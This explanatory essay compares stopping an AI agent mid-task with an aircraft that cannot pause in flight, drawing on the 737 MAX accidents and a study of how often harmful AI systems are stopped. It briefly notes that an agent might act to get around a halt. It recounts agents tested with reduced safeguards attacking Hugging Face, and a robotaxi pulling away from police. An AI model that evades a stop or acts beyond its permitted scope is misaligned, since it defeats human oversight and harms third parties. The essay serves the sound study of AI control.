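# Stopping an AI Agent Mid-Task, Compared with an Aircraft That Cannot Be Paused in Flight

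## Why an agent can be stopped and an aircraft in flight cannot

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as editing files or making payments. When an agent goes wrong, its *operator*, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for stopping it, can usually stop it first and look for the cause afterwards. Pilots cannot stop an aircraft in flight, so when something fails they must find the cause while they keep flying.

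Being able to stop an agent mid-task is often an advantage for its operator. How much it helps depends on what the agent was doing when it stopped and what keeps happening around it. An agent that was sorting photographs can probably sit idle for a week, but the operator can't count on that if the agent was halfway through moving money.

### An aeroplane has no stopped state in the air

A wing produces lift only while air flows over it. The standard formula is

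$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S C_L$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the airspeed, $S$ the area of the wing and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the lift, as Parson explains in *Slow Steady Sure*, a safety article for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By the same arithmetic, an aeroplane that slows to half its speed at a fixed angle of attack keeps a quarter of its lift.

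A pilot can make up for lost speed by raising the nose, which increases the angle of attack and with it $C_L$. Past a critical angle, however, the wing stalls, meaning that the air separates from its upper surface, lift falls and drag rises. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* attributes stalls to the angle rather than to low airspeed as such, and a pilot who pulls up hard enough can stall a fast aeroplane too. In steady level flight, though, lift has to equal weight, and because $C_L$ has a maximum, there is a minimum speed, always above zero, below which the two cannot balance.

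An aeroplane that loses its engine can still glide, giving up height to maintain airspeed. Kitplanes' *FOFUS* accepts that a single-engine aeroplane is safe after an engine failure if the pilot always keeps a survivable landing place within gliding reach. A crew with working engines can circle to delay landing, but this burns fuel, and an airliner cannot refuel in flight. It first reaches a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave a system unattended without harm growing, on the ground. Even the FAA order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing", as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

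### Systems that stop and systems that must keep working

Engineers call a control system *fail-safe* if it can respond to a fault by quickly reaching a safe state, which often means stopping. When railway signalling breaks down, for example, the equipment can turn every signal red to stop the trains. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault because no safe state is close enough to reach. Whether a designer can build a fail-safe system or needs a fail-operational one depends mostly on what the system controls. If the computer shuts itself down, a train may stop on its track, but nobody can steer an aeroplane that has no mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces.

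*Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, a 1994 survey by Lala and Harper, reports that some aerodynamically unstable fighter aircraft can begin to diverge from controlled flight unless correct control inputs arrive every 40 to 100 milliseconds. It contrasts these aircraft with the computers that handle bank transactions and airline bookings, which can take seconds over a transaction without disaster. Staff can usually find incorrect transactions by audit and roll them back. Most AI agents that do office work are much more like the bank computers than the fighters.

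A crew or a computer can switch off some parts of an aircraft. Lala and Harper gave the engine controller as an example: if one of its two computers fails, the engine shuts down, which is tolerable because the aeroplane has another engine. A pilot can also safely abandon an automatic landing in zero visibility, but only down to a certain height, and the aircraft keeps flying afterwards. At 100 feet above the ground, the pilot climbs away if the system can no longer survive a further fault. Otherwise the landing proceeds, and the system has to keep working for the last seconds before touchdown.

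### What happens between an agent's steps

An agent can be stopped mid-task, unlike an aircraft in flight, because of how it runs. The model itself only produces text. The *runtime* is the ordinary software around it that calls the model, holds its permissions and carries out the actions it requests, each of which is a *tool call*. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, describes the loop. The runtime sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The runtime executes the calls and returns the results to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

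In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a program file. On its first turn the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second it reads two files. On the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which all pass, and it then reports that the job is finished. A developer can cap the number of turns. A cap of two would have stopped this agent before it changed anything, while a cap of three would have left the edit in place. By default there is no cap, and the agent runs until the model finishes on its own.

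Other companies' agents work in much the same way. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes such a loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and treats it as common to all AI agents. In GitHub's Copilot agent each pass through the loop is exactly one call to the model, and each call carries the full history of the conversation, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*. The loop therefore has no momentum. If the runtime does not make the next call, the model produces nothing more for that agent, and the history stays as it was for a second or a month. The opportunities to stop are frequent as well: an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, as OpenAI notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. (OpenAI uses "turn" for everything the agent does in answer to one message from the user, Anthropic for a single trip round the loop.)

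Perez builds a legal argument on this division of labour. When an operator asks a model to send an email, the model just outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program holding the account sends it. A model's refusal to stop is also just text until some program acts on it. Since that program is conventional software, the operator can stop it whatever the model writes, for example by closing the account or cutting the connection.

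That argument holds for the loop, but a tool call may already have started something that continues after the loop stops, such as a bank transfer or a program on another machine. Blocking a single call does not stop the agent, because the model receives the rejection as the call's result and typically tries a different approach, as Anthropic warns developers.

### A refund agent, and some terms

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to pay refunds. The agent has three workers, each running its own loop, and together they make 20 refunds a minute. Each refund takes three steps: the worker records it in the shop's database, pays the customer through an outside payment provider, and emails the customer. The agent reaches these services with an access token that lasts 60 minutes. Together the workers complete one step a second on average, and each finishes a refund about every nine seconds. If the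 workers are always busy, stopping the agent at an arbitrary moment will usually catch three refunds partway through, possibly each at a different step.

A *halt* is any stop in an agent's activity, whether or not the agent can resume. A *pause* is a halt that the runtime makes between steps and that the operator intends to resume from. In a *freeze*, the operating system or virtual machine suspends the agent's processes and keeps their memory intact. A *kill* terminates the processes and loses whatever was only in memory. A *rate limit* caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time without halting it, such as two refunds a minute for the refund agent.

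The *sandbox* is the restricted computing environment in which the agent is meant to stay. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service, such as the refund agent's access token. *External state* is whatever the agent has changed outside its own runtime, which here means database records, payments and sent emails. An *in-flight action* is one that another system has received but whose result has not come back, such as a payment request that a worker has sent and the provider has not yet answered.

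A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. An *idempotency key* is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. For example, a worker that received no confirmation of a payment can resend the request with the same key without paying the customer twice.

### Three questions inside one claim

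The claim that an operator can stop an agent first and diagnose it later raises three questions that have to be answered separately.

1. Can the operator stop the activity?
2. Does the world wait while it is stopped?
3. Is the stopped condition safe?

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, events around it would continue if it did, and stopping would not leave it in a safe condition. The refund agent looks easy to stop, at least for the three loops, but it is less clear whether everything around it pauses too. The payment provider still processes requests it has already accepted, and customers still expect their money. Stopping the agent may be harmless, or it may leave a database record of a refund that nobody has paid.

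Whether a system can wait and whether it is safe while it waits are separate questions. Suppose an agent switches off a firewall for maintenance and its operator halts it before it can switch the firewall back on. The network is then in danger even if nothing else changes. Perez gives a real case from the railways. In July 2013 a crew parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it by themselves. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away and the train, which had been stationary for hours, rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people.

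The European Union's AI Act treats two of the questions as one. It requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. As Perez objects, the Act does not define a safe state.

### Perez's four types of stop, and the aircraft

Perez sorts stops into four types, each with a typical example: the simple stop of an escalator, the sequenced shutdown of a process plant, the networked stop of a railway, and the distributed stop that agentic AI calls for. Perez compares them by what stop is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The table below instead compares them on the three questions and adds a row for an aircraft in flight. That row and the choice of columns are additions to Perez's scheme. Perez discusses the grounding of aircraft but does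 not place an aircraft in flight among the four types.

| Case | Can the operator stop it? | Does the world wait? | Is the stopped condition safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Yes, and so can any bystander | Mostly | Generally, though a sudden stop can injure riders |
| Process plant | Yes, in a set order | No, heat and pressure remain | Only after the full sequence |
| Railway | Yes, within braking distance | No, other trains are moving | If the crew secures the train and signals protect it |
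| Agentic AI | Often only in part | Depends on the task | Depends on what the agent left unfinished |
| Aircraft in flight | Only by landing | No, fuel or height runs down | On the ground |

Even an escalator's stop button works only if someone decides to press it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He later died.

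Of the machines in the table, the aircraft is probably most like the process plant, since both reach safety through an ordered sequence that takes time. Plant operators can begin that sequence where they are, but a flight crew has to find a runway first. A capable AI agent might act to get around a halt, which none of the other machines would do. Perez also finds that the power to stop an agent is divided among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the provider of the computing infrastructure, each of which can stop only part of it. The flight crew is better off in this respect because all the controls it needs are in one cockpit.

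## Working on a fault while the aircraft keeps flying

A flight crew has every control it needs in one cockpit, but it must keep flying the aircraft while it works out what has gone wrong. Accident investigators can reconstruct these minutes almost second by second from the flight recorders, so their reports show how long each crew had and how it used the time.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crew was trying to counter a system that moved part of the tail, paused and moved it again. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

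### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aeroplane's tail. On the 737 an electric motor can tilt it, which pushes the nose up or down. Pilots call this trimming, and a correctly trimmed aircraft needs hardly any force on the control column to hold it steady. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position in units from 0 to 17, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.

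The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The following sequence uses details from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610.

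1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold.
2. It ran the motor to tilt the stabiliser nose-down. The first such movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 on the Ethiopian one.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could interrupt MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, and use the same switches to reverse the movement.
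5. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again if the reading was still high.

Boeing assumed that a pilot who used the trim switches would keep pressing them until the aircraft was back in neutral trim. On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a false reading, about 21 degrees too high on the Lion Air aircraft and up to 59 degrees above the right sensor on the Ethiopian one. The reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so when a pilot interrupted MCAS with the trim switches, it activated again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column did not stop it either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling.

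### What Boeing assumed about reaction time

When Boeing assessed the danger from MCAS, it assumed that pilots would react in three seconds if the system moved the stabiliser by mistake. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing took this figure from FAA guidance and did not test what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

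According to the timelines in the two final reports, the Lion Air captain first trimmed against MCAS 11 seconds after it started, and the Ethiopian captain 14 seconds after. In both cases, MCAS had already completed its first trim movement. These figures measure only the response that could undo the trim, not pulling on the column, which pilots can do sooner.

The NTSB's September 2019 report gives no number of seconds. It quotes FAA guidance that the pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce the forces on the column. Its main criticism is that Boeing's flight simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement MCAS would have caused, but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier, but they had none of the other alerts that a faulty sensor produces.

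The accident crews had many more alerts. One false reading set off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and also produced messages that the airspeeds and altitudes on the two pilots' displays disagreed. Each alert had its own explanation and could send a crew to a different checklist. The fault had also appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with another crew. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights, and that none of the responses matched what Boeing had assumed.

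The NTSB concluded that the accident crews lacked tools for identifying the most effective response. Among other measures, it asked the FAA to develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require such systems. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the recommendations concerned a gap between the assumptions and real experience, and that the agency had not analysed the pilots' actions.

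### How the two crews spent their time

The Lion Air crew had 9 minutes and 21 seconds between the first MCAS movement and the end of the recording. The captain flew while the first officer handled the radio and the checklists. According to the KNKT report, the captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist at 23:24:05. The first officer could not find it, and a minute later told the captain that there wasn't one. Six seconds after that, he began reading it from page 10.1 of the handbook, and he was still working through it at 23:27:58. While he searched and read, he also had to answer five heading instructions from the controller.

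It was also the wrong checklist for MCAS. The checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself would have led the crew to two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The investigators found that the crew never identified the problem as a stabiliser moving by itself.

The captain was also busy countering MCAS, which activated 26 times between 23:25:27 and the end of the recording, or about once every 15 seconds. For five minutes he trimmed back after each activation and kept the stabiliser mostly around 5 or 6 units. At 23:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over.

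The recording ended exactly a minute after the first officer said "I have control". In that last minute, MCAS ran the stabiliser nose-down for a total of about 23 seconds in four long bursts, while he trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the force on his control column rose from 65 pounds to 93.

The Ethiopian crew had much less time. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, the left sensor failed at 05:38:44, MCAS first acted at 05:40:00, and the recorders stopped at about 05:43:44. That gave the crew about five minutes from the first sign of trouble, and about 3 minutes and 44 seconds from the first MCAS movement.

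For most of that time both pilots needed their hands for flying. The nose rose when both pulled on the column and fell when only one did, so whenever one pilot let go to try something else, the aircraft began to lose its climb. They still made some progress with the diagnosis. At about 05:42:47, less than a minute before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to check a caution light, and they named the left angle-of-attack vane, which had in fact failed.

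### Air France 447 and Qantas 32

The NTSB compares the MAX crews' difficulties with those of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, had become blocked. The French investigators found that the successive messages on the display did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or connect it with the right procedure. According to the French final report of 2012, the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 and the recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, at 02:14:28.

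Ice crystals had blocked the probes, and valid airspeeds returned after about a minute. By then the aircraft was climbing steeply and losing speed, and it soon stalled. Diagnosing the probe fault would no longer have been enough, because it had led to a second problem, the stall.

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time. On 4 November 2010, one of the Airbus A380's four engines burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems. The crew flew a holding pattern near the airport while they completed the initial procedures for dozens of fault messages, which took about 50 minutes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 final report. They landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed, and nobody on board was hurt.

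How long a crew can spend diagnosing a fault depends much more on whether the fault keeps disrupting control of the aircraft than on how complicated it is. Qantas 32 seems to have had more faults than either of the MAX aircraft, yet its crew had many times longer to work on them. The aircraft remained controllable and three engines kept running, so the pilots could stabilize it early and then work through the messages. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, two of them aboard to carry out checks. The MAX crews never had a stable condition to return to, because MCAS disturbed the aircraft again every time they corrected it.

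### Putting a number on thinking time

The investigation of US Airways flight 1549 shows roughly how much harm a delay can do. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese about two minutes after take-off from LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

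Investigators had pilots fly the situation in a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway instead. According to the official accident report of 2010, the pilots made 15 usable attempts to reach an airport. In 14 of them, they turned towards the airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight of these succeeded. In the other, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia and did not reach the runway.

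The investigators allowed those 35 seconds for recognising the bird strike and deciding what to do. That is about a sixth of the time the real crew had in the air after losing thrust. The delay matters mostly because of the distance it adds. An aeroplane flying away from a runway at 200 knots covers almost two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and without engine power it has to glide the same distance back.

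A single delayed attempt is weak evidence, particularly since several of the attempts with an immediate turn also failed. The simulator pilots knew what was coming and had been briefed on the manoeuvre, so they probably did better than a surprised crew could have. The experiment at least shows why an ordinary pause for thought could rule out an option that was already marginal.

| Flight | Start of the period | End of the period | Time |
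|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | First MCAS movement | End of recording | 9 min 21 s |
| Ethiopian 302 | First MCAS movement | End of recording | 3 min 44 s |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnects | End of recording | 4 min 23 s |
| US Airways 1549 | Loss of thrust | Landing on the river | About 3 min 30 s |
| Qantas 32 | Engine failure | Landing | About 1 h 45 min |

### The stops that a crew does have

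Before take-off, crews calculate a decision speed called V1. Up to that speed they can reject the take-off and still stop on the runway, and above it they normally have to continue. If a fault appears early enough, the crew can stop the aircraft and do all the diagnosis on the ground.

Neither MAX crew had that chance. On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started three seconds after the automatic V1 call. The flight recorder shows that the two angle-of-attack sensors already disagreed by 21 degrees at 80 knots, 16 seconds before V1, but the crew got no alert. The MAX's software showed this alert only if the airline had bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not, and even then it worked only in the air. On the Ethiopian flight, an angle-of-attack sensor failed 12 seconds after the V1 call, just after the aircraft left the ground.

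A crew that is unhappy with its approach can go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. This uses some fuel but gives the crew another attempt. Crews rarely go around, even when an approach is unstable.

Holding is closer to a pause. The crew flies a repeated oval at a fixed height, so it needs few new instructions and can give more attention to the fault. The Lion Air first officer requested "some holding point for our condition now" 77 seconds after the stick shaker began. The controller asked what the problem was and was told it was the flight controls, but never acknowledged the request. A hold might have spared the crew the later heading changes, but it would not have stopped MCAS, which had not yet acted when they asked.

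The Ethiopian crew tried to gain time by climbing. FlightGlobal reports that they aimed for 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in the area, so that they could start diagnosing the problem there. At 05:43:11 they had almost reached it, according to the altitude in the EAIB report. The aircraft crashed about half a minute later.

### Switching off the automation

Pilots can also switch off the automatic system that is causing trouble and fly the aircraft themselves. The Lion Air crew did this unknowingly, since neither their flight manual nor their training covered MCAS. Soon after MCAS first activated, they extended the flaps again, which disabled it for about two minutes because it worked only with the flaps fully retracted. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again.

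The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, stopped MCAS deliberately. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed that it was trimming itself nose-down and moved the two cutout switches, which remove power from the stabiliser motor. When he later switched the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed, using a cockpit wheel that moves the stabiliser mechanically.

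That is about as close as a crew can get to stopping first and diagnosing later. They had found which part was causing the trouble and could leave the reason for later. But the captain's written report after landing listed three cockpit alerts and left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. The aircraft took off as flight 610 the next morning.

### What the cutout switches left behind

The same switches worked when the Ethiopian crew used them. The timeline in the EAIB report shows what happened to the stabiliser before and after.

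The stabiliser was at 4.6 units when the autopilot disconnected. MCAS first moved it to 2.1, and the captain trimmed it back to 2.3. MCAS activated again for about seven seconds, until the captain interrupted it and trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, returning the stabiliser to 2.3. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they moved the switches at about 05:40:38.

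Five seconds later MCAS triggered a third time, but the stabiliser did not move. BEA, the French investigation agency, gives the same account. The crew had therefore used the switches to stop MCAS 38 seconds after it first acted, but the stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, about half the reading before MCAS began. To keep the nose from dropping, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes.

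The switches also cut all power to the motor, so along with MCAS the pilots lost their own electric trim, the easiest means of correcting this. That left the hand wheel. At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working, and the first officer said that it wasn't and offered to try it manually. Nine seconds later he reported, "It is not working."

The aircraft's speed rose from 332 knots when the crew moved the switches to 367 knots two and a half minutes later. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so that increase alone would have raised them by about 22 per cent. This was not a safe state, because waiting in it got harder the longer it lasted.

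At about 05:43:04 the captain said "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. By 05:43:11 the electric trim was working again. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators thought the crew were most likely looking for another way to relieve the force on the column. The crew also tried to engage the autopilot at that moment, which the 737 allows only with the cutout switches in their normal position.

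The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots, which left the stabiliser at 2.3 units. While the motor had power, MCAS could also use it to move the stabiliser. At 05:43:21 MCAS activated for a fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1.0. Within seconds the aircraft was in a dive that the crew could not pull out of.

The cutout could only hold the stabiliser where it was when the crew moved the switches, and that position mattered enough that investigators later argued about it. AIN (2022) reports the NTSB's view that fully countering MCAS with electric trim would have kept the column forces controllable, even after the switches were moved to cutout. Flightradar24 describes a wider disagreement, in which the US and French agencies gave the crew's actions more weight than the Ethiopian report did.

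An operator can run into the same difficulty with an AI agent. If one of the refund agent's workers pays the wrong customer and the operator stops the agent by cancelling its access token, the payment still stands and the agent can no longer use that access to correct it. The operator has to find another way to get the money back, but can generally take an hour to do so without endangering anyone.

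## Noticing the fault and deciding to stop

Both 737 MAX crews knew within seconds that something was wrong, though neither fully worked out what. The operator of an AI agent often has the opposite problem, because they could easily stop the agent but don't know that they should. Sometimes the person who notices the fault has no power to stop the agent.

### Alarms, and whether anyone hears them

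A cockpit alarm reaches pilots who are already on watch. When the stick shaker starts, one pilot is usually holding the control column and a second sits within arm's reach. The 737 MAX captains needed some seconds to respond to MCAS, but they were already at the controls.

Agents often run with nobody watching, which is a large part of their appeal. Suppose the shop's refund agent, left running overnight, starts paying the wrong customers at midnight. The staff may find out when they arrive at eight, after the agent has made 9,600 refunds, or when a customer complains.

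The runtime can record every tool call, but the record helps only if a person reads it or a program checks it in time. A program that does this is harder to write than an aircraft's stall warning, which compares a measurement with a limit known in advance. A refund to the wrong customer looks much like a refund to the right one, with a plausible amount and a valid account number. An alarm on the total paid per hour would catch an agent that pays too much, but probably not one that pays the wrong people at the normal rate.

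Alarms can also be false, as when one failed sensor set off the MAX's stick shaker. A pilot can hardly ignore a shaking control column, but an operator who gets false alerts on their phone every night will probably start to ignore them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. Those four days seem to run from Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report places the attack several days before that announcement.

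| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 | Last day of the attack | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly | 10 |

Hugging Face noticed the fault but could act only on its own systems. It could not halt the agents and did not know whom to ask. OpenAI could halt them, but for nine days it did not know they were the attackers.

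A flight crew is aboard the aircraft, so the people who can act on a fault are usually among the first to notice it. An agent can do harm on another company's computers, where its operator may not see it. The refund agent would be easier to trace, because its payments leave from the shop's own account. One incident is weak evidence of how long tracing usually takes, especially since a test of hacking is an unusual job for an agent, but OpenAI is probably better equipped than most operators to watch its agents.

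### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a nonprofit runs on the model of aviation and product-safety registries. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 independently of each other.

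The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch. The agency orders include the grounding of the 737 MAX, because the database lists the MCAS crashes as an AI incident.

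It is not always obvious what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez codes this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, and the grounding of the MAX three days after the second crash. Some of the stops in the study therefore came after people had died but still protected others at risk.

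The two models chose the same answer about what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and the same answer about feasibility in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. By the formula, chance would have produced about 63 per cent agreement on the first and 41 per cent on the second. The 63 per cent is high because most incidents fall into one category, "no stop", and Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement in that situation.

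Perez settled the disagreements with rules written before they were applied to the whole set, and personally decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm. Settling the contested cases the other way would have raised the share with no stop to about 86 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed the coding of five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

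The database itself is probably a bigger problem than the coding, because it collects reports of things that went wrong. If an operator notices an agent misbehaving and stops it before it does any damage, there is often nothing to report. The database includes some near misses, but 80 per cent is still probably higher than the true rate at which people fail to stop harmful systems.

### What was missing

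The study also classifies the 972 incidents without a stop by what could have stopped the system. It classifies none as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In 506, the technical means existed but no one had the legal or institutional authority to require their use. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the technology first.

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is one example of missing authority. US courts kept using it for years after researchers and litigants had raised its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it. The total of 506 also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. Perez counted them as cases of missing authority, although nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who gives that obstacle more weight would classify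 many of them as technical.

Perez also sorted systems by autonomy. Non-agentic systems only produce an output or react to a momentary condition, assistive ones help a person decide, and agentic ones pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Stops were more likely for more autonomous systems, rising from 18 per cent of incidents for non-agentic systems to 23 per cent for assistive and 32 per cent for agentic ones. With the type of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. It is unclear from the data whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines pose greater risks.

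The table combines these results. Perez does not report the column for unused stops by autonomy, but it follows from the other figures by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

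The most common failure with agentic systems was that nobody used an available stop. This happened in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, or 57 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for non-agentic systems. Perez emphasises that agentic systems mostly lacked the technology for a stop, but this is true only among the 35 agentic incidents where no stop was available, 30 of which lacked the technology.

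That result needs some caution because the models agreed less often on a system's autonomy than on what stopped it, and Perez admits that it is hard to tell an unused stop from an absent one. Both judgements concern something that never happened, so the coder has to imagine who might have stopped the system, and with what.

The agentic group also contains few agents like one that might run a shop's refunds. It includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. Of the 30 cases of missing technology, 15 concerned vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car that fails to detect a lorry needs better hazard detection before it can be stopped in time, whereas a software agent's runtime can already block the next call. For office agents, missing technology is probably a smaller problem than in this group, and failure to use an available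 stop may well be a larger one.

A system resisted being stopped in just two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Even people who are on watch, trained and free to act often don't stop. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon the landing and go around if an approach is unstable, for example if the aircraft is still too fast or too far above the normal descent path when it reaches a set height, typically 1,000 or 500 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

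Most of the other 97 per cent land safely, which probably teaches crews that they can continue. A go-around has its own risks, since the crew must change quickly from descending to climbing close to the ground. The captain may also be asked to explain it afterwards.

The operator of an agent has some of the same reasons to hesitate. The alarm may be false, the agent is doing useful work, and whoever stops it may have to justify the lost hours. But a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than a mistaken go-around, so an operator can reasonably stop on weaker evidence. The shop could also have the runtime pause the agent when refunds pass a daily limit. The agent would then stay paused until the staff decided to restart it.

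Willingness to help isn't enough either. At the escalator near Boston, according to Perez, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and then moved on without pressing the stop button.

### Who may order a stop

A captain who decides to go around needs nobody's permission, because US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the flight. The shop can also stop its own agent whenever it wants, provided its staff know who is allowed to do it. The law matters more when the operator doesn't want to stop, or when somebody else is harmed.

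Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation.

- **The EU's AI Act** leaves the stop to the organisation using the system and the person it assigns as overseer. No public authority may use the stop button. Authorities can take a system off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
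- **South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization** lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body behind it.
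- **Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence**, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension themselves. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility.

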